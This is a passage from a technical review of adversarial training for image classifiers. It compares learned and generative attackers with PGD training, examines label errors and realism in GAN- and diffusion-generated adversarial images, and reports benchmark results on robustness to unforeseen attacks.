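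Constantly updating the attacker still clearly helped. Wang and Yu also trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples made in advance against a fixed network, and this classifier was only 11.35% accurate under white-box PGD.

Dong and colleagues changed what the attacker produces. Instead of one perturbation for each image, it outputs a probability distribution over perturbations. In the simplest version, each pixel value has a mean μ and a spread σ, and

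δ = ε · tanh(μ + σr)

where r is a fresh random number. The attacker maximises the average loss over this distribution plus a small reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Without the reward, the best distribution would shrink to the single worst point, because an average can't exceed the maximum. The method would then be ordinary adversarial training.

They tried three ways of finding the distribution. The first fits μ and σ to each image separately, in seven steps with five random samples per step, and takes nearly five times as long as PGD training. The second trains a network to output μ and σ. The third trains a network that also takes a random vector and outputs the perturbation directly, without a formula for the distribution.

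The results below are for one CIFAR-10 architecture with ε = 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every white-box attack in the test.

| Training method | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 100 steps | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step examples | 93.80% | 79.86% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 86.91% | 58.30% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
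| Jiang and colleagues' method, rerun | 88.15% | 65.50% | 47.14% | not given |
| Distribution fitted to each image | 86.89% | 60.41% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
| Distribution from a network | 87.82% | 62.42% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| Perturbations from a network and a random vector | 88.00% | 64.89% | 51.23% | 49.81% |

Dong and colleagues tested with 20-step and 100-step PGD, a version of PGD with a different loss, and an attack on the network's internal features. They also used an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs alone. It was less effective than the white-box attacks, so there was no sign of gradient masking. These tests are much stronger than those in the earlier papers, which all predate AutoAttack, but they don't include AutoAttack either.

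The table suggests that using a distribution helped more than learning the attacker. Fitting a distribution to each image worked best. Replacing that search with a network lowered the score by about half to three-quarters of a point, which Dong and colleagues suspected was due to the network's limited capacity. Training with Jiang and colleagues' attacker, which outputs a single perturbation, did worse than training with PGD under the 100-step attack. Jiang and colleagues had reported better robustness with less computation than existing methods, but Dong and colleagues could not reproduce those results with the published settings and used their own for the rerun.

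The advantage over PGD training also depends on how good the PGD training is. When Dong and colleagues used a stronger recipe with early stopping and a larger network, PGD training reached 54.20% accuracy under the 100-step attack. The two network-based versions reached 54.58% and 54.43%, leads of 38 and 23 images out of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set.

Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, also combined a GAN with adversarial training, but their generator doesn't replace PGD. It makes additional images, and PGD perturbs them. They found that PGD training kept the loss gradient small around training images, but the gradient kept growing around test images. They hoped generated images would fill the gaps in the training data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong PGD attack rose from 29.6% to 36.4%. The method resembles later PGD training on diffusion-generated images, and its gains are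 not evidence for learned attackers.

### Cheaper forms of PGD training

PGD training can also be made faster without a second network. "Free" adversarial training uses a single backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the image. It updates the weights and the perturbation together, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can grow stronger. Each weight update takes one pass through the classifier, compared with two for single-step training (one to make the adversarial example and one to update the weights) and eight for seven-step PGD.

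Learned attackers therefore have to compete with these methods on compute. Dong and colleagues' attacker can't use less compute than single-step training, because its input includes a one-step adversarial example.

But single-step training can fail completely against PGD, as it did in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues and in the first row of the table above. This kind of failure, called catastrophic overfitting, can happen within a single pass over the training data, whereas robust overfitting develops gradually and leaves much of the robustness intact.

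Citing Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), Dong and colleagues note that this vulnerability affects single-step training without a random starting point or early stopping. A trainer can also run a short PGD attack periodically and stop training when accuracy under that attack starts to collapse.

The learned attackers in the table did not cause a collapse, but they may have caused a milder form of the same problem. Accuracy under the one-step attack exceeds accuracy under 100-step PGD by about 9 points after PGD training, 11 to 14 points for Dong and colleagues' two network-based versions, and 18 points for the rerun of Jiang and colleagues' method. A wide gap means that the one-step attack misses many adversarial examples that a longer search finds, and an even better search might find more.

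### A fair test

None of these experiments shows that a learned attacker trains a clearly more robust classifier than well-tuned PGD. The best evidence, from a single 2020 paper, is for similar robustness in about half the training time. AutoAttack could easily change the ranking. It lowered the measured robustness of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by three points, many times the lead that Dong and colleagues found with the stronger recipe. Evaluating with PGD alone can also be misleading. In their experiments, one earlier defence scored 68.81% under 100-step PGD but 37.40% against all the attacks combined.

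A decisive comparison would give every method the same classifier, training images and total computing time, including the time spent training the attacker. If an update with a learned attacker takes half as long as one with PGD, PGD training should get half as many updates, or fewer steps in each. The comparison should also include single-step and "free" training, use early stopping for every method, and use AutoAttack as the final test. Researchers should also train a new attacker on each finished classifier, since Wang and Yu's classifier failed that test badly.

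A search that takes less compute would be most useful in long training runs, such as those with diffusion-generated images. A learned attacker could perturb these images as PGD does, so generators could be used both to make training images and to perturb them.

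## Are generated adversarial images realistic and correctly labelled?

Every generator produces some mislabelled images, such as a picture of a 1 with the label 7, and a classifier that trains on them learns mistakes. Diffusion-augmented PGD training uses generated images with little or no selection, so if 1% of the generator's images have the wrong label, about 1% of the generated training images do too. Training on generated adversarial images can make that share much larger, because it keeps only images to which the classifier gives a different label from the intended one, and sometimes the classifier's label is correct.

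### How selection concentrates labelling errors

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images of digits, and 1% of them show a different digit from their label. Suppose also that the classifier misclassifies 1% of digits, independently of the generator's mistakes. Its prediction then differs from the label on 99 of the 9,900 correctly labelled images, which it misclassifies, and on about 99 of the 100 wrongly labelled ones, which it classifies correctly. A trainer who keeps only these roughly 200 images therefore raises the share of wrong labels from 1% to about 50%.

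A more accurate classifier makes this worse. If it misclassifies only 0.1% of digits, about 10 of some 110 disagreements are the classifier's mistakes, and about 90% of the selected images have the wrong label.

Latent search and StyleGAN training do better than this because they steer generation toward images the classifier gets wrong, rather than sampling until one appears. If the search could fool the classifier on every correctly labelled image without changing the digit it shows, the share of wrong labels would fall back to 1%. But the search can also succeed by changing the digit, for example by turning a 7 into a 1, which a good classifier will call "1" while the image is still labelled "7".

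The advantage also shrinks as training succeeds. Once the search fools the classifier on only 20% of the correctly labelled images, it finds 1,980 mistakes by the classifier and the same 100 labelling errors, so labelling errors are about 5% of the total. When it fools the classifier on only 1%, they are once more about half of the total. Adversarial training with a fixed generator therefore tends to get worse data as the classifier becomes more robust, unless someone checks the labels.

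### Human tests of GAN images

When Song and colleagues attacked the two MNIST classifiers that have mathematical guarantees, annotators rejected the intended label for 11% to 13% of the images that fooled the classifiers. The annotators were almost always right about real digits, so carelessness cannot explain most of these rejections.

The selection effect may explain why images intended as 1s did worst. If a classifier rarely misclassifies a real 1, many of the generated "1s" that fool it will be badly drawn or show something else.

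Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on latent-search images lowered clean accuracy, which they attributed partly to poor image quality. They argued that image quality drops when a search requires two classifiers to disagree. Wrong labels could also have contributed to the lower accuracy.

An image can have the right label and still look artificial. To test realism, Song and colleagues paired each adversarial image with a real digit and asked annotators which one was synthetic. Annotators who couldn't tell the two apart would be right half the time. For comparison, Song and colleagues raised the PGD budget until PGD succeeded about as often as latent search.

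| Classifier attacked | PGD budget | Annotators identified the PGD image | Annotators identified the latent-search image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker guarantee | 0.31 | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Stronger guarantee | 0.20 | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits looked more natural than PGD images of similar strength, but people still picked them out more than three-quarters of the time. The comparison also favours latent search, because the PGD images used budgets two to three times the 0.1 that the guarantees covered.

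Results were much better for StyleGAN images. Poursaeed and colleagues showed workers 4,800 adversarial images from LSUN, half with altered style variables and half with altered noise variables. Three workers labelled each image, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended label. The figure was 98.7% for style changes and 99.7% for noise changes. The style changes made a few images unrecognisable.

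In a second test, workers judged whether images were real or generated. They judged 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN images to be real, compared with 74.3% of those with altered noise and 70.8% of those with altered style. The adversarial changes therefore lowered this rate by at most about four percentage points, and most of what made the images look generated was already present in ordinary StyleGAN output.

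This is the best evidence that generated adversarial images can keep their labels, but the task was easy. Bedrooms and churches differ much more than 7s and 1s do, and a StyleGAN trained only on bedrooms, the paper's own example, is unlikely to produce a church by accident, whereas a single generator for all ten digits can easily confuse two of them. The 99.2% was also measured on only one set of images. If the classifier becomes harder to fool during training, a larger share of the later images could be wrongly labelled.

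### Fine-tuning a generator to fool a classifier

Dunn and colleagues trained a GAN's generator on two conflicting objectives: making images realistic and fooling a classifier. They kept the usual GAN loss, which rewards realistic images of the intended class, and added an attack loss equal to the classifier's score for the intended class minus its highest score for any other class. The attack loss is negative when the classifier gets the image wrong.

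Training failed when they minimised the sum of the two losses from a random start. To find out why, they measured the cosine of the angle between the two losses' gradients at every step. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. For random directions in such a large network, it would almost always be within 0.001 of zero. During training it moved towards −1, so almost any update that made the images more adversarial also made them less realistic.

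One of the three remedies Dunn and colleagues used was to train the GAN on realism alone at first, so that the search for adversarial images began among realistic ones. The gradients then conflicted much less.

The next remedy was to stop rewarding a loss that was already low enough. They replaced the sum with a product:

loss = s(GAN loss) · s(attack loss)

where s(l) = 2 + l if l is positive and 1 + eˡ otherwise. When the correct class leads by 2, s is 4, and closing that gap lowers s to 2. Once a wrong class leads by 2, s is about 1.14, and doubling the lead only lowers it to 1.02. The generator therefore gains little by making a mistake more extreme.

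The attack loss still tended to dominate. Nearly all the images fooled the classifier, but they were visibly unrealistic. The last remedy was to use the combined loss on a random 10% of the training steps and the ordinary GAN loss on the rest. Raising this share makes more attacks succeed but makes the images less realistic.

When Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned the GAN, 80% of the images that fooled the MNIST classifier that had guaranteed robustness showed the intended digit. Without fine-tuning, far fewer images fooled it, and only 66% of these showed the intended digit, or 58% when the classifier had to give a particular wrong answer. This is close to a direct demonstration of the selection effect. Fine-tuning produced more genuine mistakes by the classifier, so the generator's own errors made up a smaller share of the images that fooled it.

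The higher figure of 90% against an ordinary classifier fits the same pattern, because a classifier that is easier to fool makes more genuine mistakes.

Fine-tuning barely affected realism on MNIST. Judges saw one generated digit among nine real ones and had to find it. They missed about 50% of the digits from the fine-tuned generator and 53% of those from the original. They would have missed 90% by guessing, so both generators often produced digits that judges could tell from real ones.

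Other learned attackers may have more serious label problems. Dunn and colleagues criticised the AT-GAN paper for assuming that every image kept its label. They also cited Sharif and colleagues' similar MNIST method, whose success rate fell from 8.34% to 0.83% when digits that people would probably not recognise were removed.

ImageNet was much harder. Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned BigGAN, one of the best image generators of the time, and within 40 training steps more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier. When they aimed for a particular wrong class, about 100 steps were usually enough to get more than 10% of the images classified as that class. But the Inception Score typically fell from about 70 to about 12. This score is high when a standard classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. BigGAN's score went from slightly better than the best published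 results of mid-2018 to the level of mid-2017.

The Inception Score relies on a classifier, so adversarial images might lower it without looking worse to people. Dunn and colleagues did not ask people to label the ImageNet images, so the share with correct labels is unknown. They suggested that longer fine-tuning might restore some of the lost realism.

### What diffusion models changed

A diffusion model makes an image over many steps, and an attacker can intervene at each one. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser* (2023), described their method as the first to generate natural adversarial examples this way. Each step of AdvDiffuser has two parts:

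1. The diffusion model removes some noise from the image.
2. PGD changes the result slightly to raise the classifier's loss, within an ℓ2 ball that shrinks as the noise does.

The next denoising step tends to remove changes that look like noise, so most of the changes that remain fit the patterns the diffusion model has learned from natural images. AdvDiffuser can start from pure noise or from a photograph. With a photograph, it estimates which regions matter most for the correct class and changes them less, which should help preserve the label.

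On CelebA, AdvDiffuser's images had an FID of 8.4, compared with 15.6 for latent search, so their overall statistics were closer to those of real faces. AdvDiffuser took 12.8 seconds per image, and latent search took 23.6. The reported success rates were 99.1% for AdvDiffuser and 91.1% for latent search, but these may not measure the same thing. The 91.1% matches the figure Song and colleagues obtained after human checks, whereas Chen and colleagues assessed their own images with automatic measures.

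They also trained classifiers on the images, which most papers on diffusion attacks do not do. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on images that AdvDiffuser made from scratch reached 61.2% clean accuracy, compared with 81.8% for one trained on altered photographs and 94.7% for ordinary training. Wrong labels could explain why training on images made from scratch worked worse than training on altered photographs, whose original labels are known. Unrealistic images could also explain it, and we could only tell the two causes apart by having people label the images.

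Later work has mostly focused on attacks. *ScoreAdv* (2025) also adds adversarial guidance at every denoising step, and can blend in a reference image to keep the result close to it. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) intervenes in only 3 to 20 steps. It took 12 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with a published time of about 125 seconds for ACA, an earlier diffusion attack. TAIGen perturbs existing images under an ℓ∞ limit, so its labels are more likely to be correct than those of images made from scratch, but it doesn't provide the wider variety that supporters of generated training images want.

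TAIGen still has a trade-off between success and image quality. On high-resolution CelebA faces, intervening in three steps gave a success rate of 77.8% and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.8 decibels, where a higher ratio means a smaller change from the original. Intervening in six steps raised success to 99.7% but lowered the ratio to 28.4. The abstract's claim of a ratio above 30 for every dataset does not hold for the settings with nearly perfect success. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that quality deteriorates on low-resolution images.

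*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) found a similar trade-off between two other diffusion attacks. AdvDiff left visible flaws at the edges of objects such as castles and aircraft carriers. VENOM's images looked natural but often failed to fool a transformer classifier.

The most careful human study so far gives little support to claims that diffusion attacks are invisible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested three diffusion attacks and three older attacks that change colours. All six altered ImageNet photographs to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). To pass, an attack's images needed an average rating demonstrably within 0.2 of the real images' average.

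| Attack | Type | Success against the classifier | Mean rating of altered images | Mean rating of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

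None of them came close to passing. AdvPP had the smallest gap, 1.1 points, but rarely fooled the classifier. ACA in effect produced new pictures, often with the main object drawn abstractly. Fazlija and colleagues suggested that a robust classifier may force an attacker to make more obvious changes, which would also affect anyone who trains on the resulting images.

The participants judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. An image that looks modified can still be useful for training if people recognise its contents. Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires it to look unmodified and have recognisable contents, but a correct label matters more for training than an unmodified appearance.

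Their results also cast doubt on automatic measures of quality. A combined score from eight such measures ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to people. It ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found its images the least convincing, and AdvPP and ACA last. Sample size may explain part of this reversal. The comparison used only successful attacks, about 2,700 images for Natural Color Fool but only about 240 for AdvPP, and Fréchet distances tend to be higher for small samples. Even so, a low FID is weak evidence that people would accept an adversarial image as real.

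Human checks are too expensive to run throughout training. One study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, and an adversarial training run can need millions of images. Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a cheaper alternative to human raters. It gave negative ratings to about 90% of the altered images from four of the attacks, but to only 29% of AdvPP's. A newer model might do better, but for use in training it would need to check labels as well as realism.

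### When PGD changes the true label

PGD avoids most of these problems because each perturbed image keeps the label of its original. But if the budget ε is large enough to change what the image shows, PGD trains the classifier to predict a label that is now wrong.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied invariance-based adversarial examples. Unlike in ordinary adversarial examples, the true label changes but the classifier keeps its old answer. For example, an image of a 3 is altered until people see a 5, but the classifier still calls it a 3.

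Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST digits by finding the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and using it to alter the original within the budget. One of them also edited 50 test digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Automatic attack changed the human label | Hand-made changes did so |
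|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tested the images with ε = 0.4 on a classifier mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of that size. The classifier gave 96% of the automatically altered digits their original label, as the proof suggests. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of those digits and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original labels still applied.

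PGD training had the same effect. A network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 agreed with people on none of the digits whose human label had changed at that budget, while an undefended network agreed on 33%. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Training that also included rotated and shifted digits helped, but with large budgets the network still did worse than an undefended one.

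The problem would remain under a different norm. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), used a linear classifier to explain why fixing one kind of mistake doesn't necessarily fix the other. A linear classifier multiplies the input by a matrix. Its sensitivity depends on how much the matrix can magnify a change to the input, and its invariance depends on how much the matrix can shrink one. A designer can make the classifier less sensitive without making it less invariant.

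Perturbation budgets on MNIST are unusually large, so these figures do not carry over directly to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, and that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. The usual budget of 8/255 is well below both.

Even at 8/255, keeping only the images that fool a classifier can raise the share with wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 attacked CIFAR-10 images invalid, which was about 7% of the test set but 28% of their best network's apparent mistakes. With PGD, as with a generator, the share of wrong labels among the images that still fool a classifier can therefore grow as the classifier becomes harder to fool.

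## How much of the attack space can a generator reach?

Training on a correctly labelled adversarial image helps only if it prepares the classifier for images that attackers will use. PGD and a generator can each produce images that the other cannot.

### A solid ball and a thin surface

An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. PGD can change the pixels in any combination as long as none changes by more than ε, so the norm ball around the digit extends in all 784 dimensions. At ε = 0.3, the ball around a digit made only of blank and fully inked pixels fills only about 10⁻⁴¹⁰ of the space.

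Dunn and colleagues used a generator with a latent code of 128 numbers. With the label fixed at 7, the generator's outputs can vary in at most 128 independent ways, so they lie on a surface with at most 128 dimensions. The surface can extend far from the training images, but it has no thickness. If images had two pixels and codes had one number, the norm ball would be a small filled square and the generator's outputs would form a curve. The curve might cross the whole space of two-pixel images and still miss almost every point in the square.

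Generated images can lie far outside the norm balls that PGD searches. Dunn and colleagues picked ten adversarial digits that looked similar to the training set and measured their distances to every training image. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.838, nearly three times the budget that Mądry and colleagues used. Each digit differed from every training image in at least 508 of its 784 pixels.

The generator falls short on small perturbations. Suppose a 784-pixel image lies exactly on the generator's 128-dimensional surface and someone adds a little random noise. On average, only 128/784 of the noise's squared length, about 16%, runs along the surface. The nearest generated image is then only about 9% closer to the noisy image than the original is. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, a 128-dimensional surface would capture only about 4% of the squared length. PGD perturbations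 are not random, and some may run along the surface, but a generator of this kind can't reproduce most of them.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, tried to teach a generator the norm ball, which PGD covers exactly without any learning. They trained it on MNIST digits with ℓ∞ noise of up to 0.3, then searched for the code that best reproduced each noisy test digit. One version had a code as long as the image, yet its average error was 0.25. A generator that learned to rotate, resize and move digits had an error of 0.11 with only 128 numbers in its code. The two tests used images of different sizes, so the comparison is rough, but the difference makes sense. An angle, a size and a position take four numbers to describe, whereas noise needs one for every pixel.

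A trainer can combine the generator's outputs with PGD perturbations. Latent search with added noise also reaches images close to the generator's outputs, and diffusion-augmented PGD training searches the full perturbation ball around each generated image.

### Images that a generator never makes

Song and colleagues' argument for generators assumed a perfect generator, one that could produce every recognisable image. Real GANs often suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of image because those are enough to fool the discriminator. A generator can also make varied images and still leave out some kinds, which is called missing support. For example, if it could draw thousands of different 7s but never one with a bar through the stem, no latent search would find a barred 7 that fools the classifier.

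GAN training may not correct these faults. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes a theorem showing that, with a discriminator of size p, the training objective can come within a small margin a of its best value even if the generator makes only on the order of p log p/a² different images.

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) proposes a way to estimate how many distinct images a generator can make, based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a sample of s generated images probably contains a duplicate, the generator can make roughly s² distinct images. Duplicates in samples of 400 would suggest about 160,000 distinct images. The estimate is too low if the generator makes one image very often and a huge number of others rarely, but such a generator would be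 a poor source of training data.

*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) reports this test's results for GANs trained on 200,000 small images. One design produced about 160,000 distinct images, and another produced about a million. A million faces would make a large training set, but an attacker can also use faces outside that set.

The dimension argument doesn't apply to a diffusion model that starts from noise with as many values as the image. Missing support can still affect it, and its denoising steps tend to remove the fine pixel noise that PGD adds, so its ordinary samples are unlikely to include many PGD-style perturbations.

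"Unrestricted" thus describes the threat model, not the output of any one generator. A_u contains every recognisable image that the classifier misclassifies, but a generator can produce only some of them. The search usually finds fewer still, because latent search penalises codes that move far from their starting point and StyleGAN training stops after ten small steps.

### Thirty rounds against a changing generator

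If one generator covers only part of the attack space, a classifier could learn that part and still fail on images from another generator. Dunn and colleagues tested this on MNIST using the classifier design from Mądry and colleagues' public challenge.

They first trained the classifier against Song and colleagues' latent search, in which the generator never changes. Training took 300 steps, each using 64 new images from the search, for a total of 19,200 images. The classifier quickly learned to resist the attack.

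They then used their own attack, which starts each round from the original generator and fine-tunes it against the current classifier, here for 5,000 steps. They added each round's 80,000 images to those from all earlier rounds and trained the classifier on the whole pool 30 times.

In the first few rounds, fine-tuning raised the share of generated images that fooled the classifier to more than 80%. It did so again about 30 rounds later, when the pool held about 2.4 million images. The classifier is unlikely to have forgotten earlier attacks, because it kept training on the images from every earlier round. Dunn and colleagues concluded that the generator had found kinds of adversarial image that the classifier had not seen, and thought the generator was unlikely to run out of them.

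Latent search explores a fixed surface of images that the generator can produce, while fine-tuning moves that surface. The classifier learned the fixed surface within 300 steps, but training on about 30 moved surfaces did not teach it to resist the next one. Dunn and colleagues' transfer results also suggest that each fine-tuned generator finds mistakes particular to its target. They made images against six classifiers and tested each set on the other five. The transferred images fooled one classifier 48% to 68% of the time. On the rest, success rates ranged from 1.3% to 47.6%, and most were below 20%.

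The experiment was limited to one dataset of simple images and one training scheme. The classifier also received new images at every step with latent search but only once per round with the fine-tuned generator, which may explain part of the difference.

Wrong labels may account for some of the 80%, because Dunn and colleagues used the attack loss in 40% of fine-tuning steps instead of their usual 10% and did not report having people label the images from this experiment. The result is good evidence that a classifier can resist one generator and still be fooled by the next, but it doesn't show that generator-based training must fail.

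### Sets learned from examples

Several researchers have tried to define a set that is broader than a norm ball but still precise enough to train and test on. Wong and Kolter's generator g takes an existing image x as well as a code z, and the set it defines is

P(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Here ε limits the norm of the latent code z, so the set of allowed codes is a ball in latent space, and the generator maps each code to a changed version of x. Training is the same as standard PGD training, except that the steps and the projection apply to z.

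The generator learns from pairs of images, such as a photograph and the same photograph in fog. Wong and Kolter used a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to compress the change between the two images into a code z and rebuild the changed image from the original and the code. They test coverage with what they call the necessary subset property. For a real pair (x, x̃), the set of images generated from x has this property with error δ if it contains an image within distance δ of x̃. PGD can search for that image by adjusting z. They proved that training the autoencoder well enough makes this error small.

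P(x) should contain something close to each real change, but the guarantee doesn't rule out images that no real change would produce. Wong and Kolter preferred a set that was too large to one that was too small, because the latter leaves out attacks. For training, though, a set that is too large could include images whose true label has changed.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and heavy compression. Three more kinds (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) were used only for testing. The last two columns show accuracy when PGD searches the learned set for the worst corruption. Half of the codes for real corruptions lie within a radius of 3.9, and three-quarters within 10.2.

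| Training | Clean | 12 known corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corruptions | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| PGD within the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
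| ℓ2 PGD training | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| ℓ∞ PGD training | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

Ordinary PGD training raised average accuracy on both groups of corruptions, though it may not have helped with every kind. Training on the learned set helped more. However, the worst-case results are biased towards that method because the attack uses the same generator as the training, and latent search on a fixed generator was also easy to defend against. The three new corruptions are a fairer test, and on them training on the learned set beat ℓ2 training by seven points. But they are not attacks, and one of them, Gaussian blur, resembles the blurs used in training. Training on random samples from the set did almost as well on these corruptions as using PGD to search it, so most of the gain came from the variety of the images rather than from searching for the worst one.

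Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, put the idea in a more general form:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

G is a model of how images vary, and δ controls the variation. If G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is a norm ball, this is ordinary PGD training. G can also be a known formula, such as a rotation by the angle δ, or a network that turns a sunny street scene into a snowy one. The network can learn from separate, unlabelled collections of sunny and snowy pictures, without matched pairs.

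For each image, the possible outputs of G form a surface with at most as many dimensions as δ, usually far fewer than the image has pixels. The set is thin, like the outputs of an ordinary generator, but it is easier to describe because it contains all versions of this scene with this kind of snow. Robey and colleagues reported gains of up to 30 percentage points over other methods on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with common corruptions. They also found that a model of variation learned on one dataset could help on another.

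These gains are in robustness to weather, lighting and similar changes, not to attackers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) therefore places the method under robustness to distribution shifts, separately from robustness to perturbations. Modeling snow prepares a classifier for snow, but an attacker can choose a change that the trainer didn't model.

### A ball measured by perception

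Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, kept the ball but changed how to measure distance. They wanted to cover every change too slight for people to notice, whether it alters colours, bends shapes or adds noise. Since no formula gives the distance that people perceive, they used LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to two images. If φ(x) is the list of the network's internal activations, suitably scaled, the distance is

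d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Perceptual adversarial training searches for the image with the highest classification loss within a fixed LPIPS distance of each training image. This search is harder than ordinary PGD because a neural network determines which images fall within that distance, so Laidlaw and colleagues developed a fast approximate attack for training.

An evaluation on a 100-class subset of ImageNet used five attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, bending, recolouring and changes to the JPEG encoding. An image counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 0.5% with ℓ∞ PGD training, 12.3% with ℓ2 PGD training and 32.5% with perceptual training, which used none of the five attacks.

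This is a large improvement in coverage, and it needs no image generator. But a sticker on a stop sign can fall outside the ball because it is visible, even though it doesn't change the sign's meaning. A newly manufactured sign is outside too, because every ball is centred on a known image. Even within the ball, Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

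### Attacks that training left out

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) provides a more independent check on how well PGD training protects against unfamiliar attacks. Its benchmark has six such attacks, including fog, snow and warping, each with settings that an attacker can optimise. A score of 100 means that a classifier resists an attack as well as networks trained against that attack. The scores below are for networks trained with ℓ∞ PGD on the same 100-class subset of ImageNet.

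| ℓ∞ training budget | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

PGD training also improves robustness to other kinds of attack. As the training budget grows beyond about 8/255, however, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks keeps rising for a while, but robustness to unseen attacks falls. ℓ2 training did better than ℓ∞ training, with a best score of 50.7. Training on both norms took twice the computation and reached only 50.9.

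Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark in a 2023 revision of the paper. The expanded benchmark has eight main attacks on the full ImageNet, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and pixelation. Each attack is a hand-written function A(x, δ) with a limit on δ, and PGD searches for the worst δ within that limit. The resulting perturbation sets have the same form as Wong and Kolter's, but use a formula instead of a learned generator.

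| Network | Adversarial training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD (4/255) | Mean accuracy under eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 15.3% | 27.7% |

PGD training raised the ResNet-50's average severalfold, but unevenly. With ℓ∞ training, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 23.9% against wood grain but only from 0.0% to 0.7% against coloured polygons. The best network in the table, DINOv2, had no adversarial training and owes its result to pretraining on a very large collection of images. ConvNeXt-V2-large failed completely under ℓ∞ PGD but still beat both PGD-trained ResNets on the unseen attacks. Resistance to PGD is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance to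 unseen attacks, though Kaufmann and colleagues found the two correlated.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested perceptual training, which scored 26.2% on a 100-class version, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-ball training. This lead is much smaller than in Laidlaw and colleagues' test. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since Kaufmann and colleagues averaged over attacks and did not require the classifier to label an image correctly under all of them.

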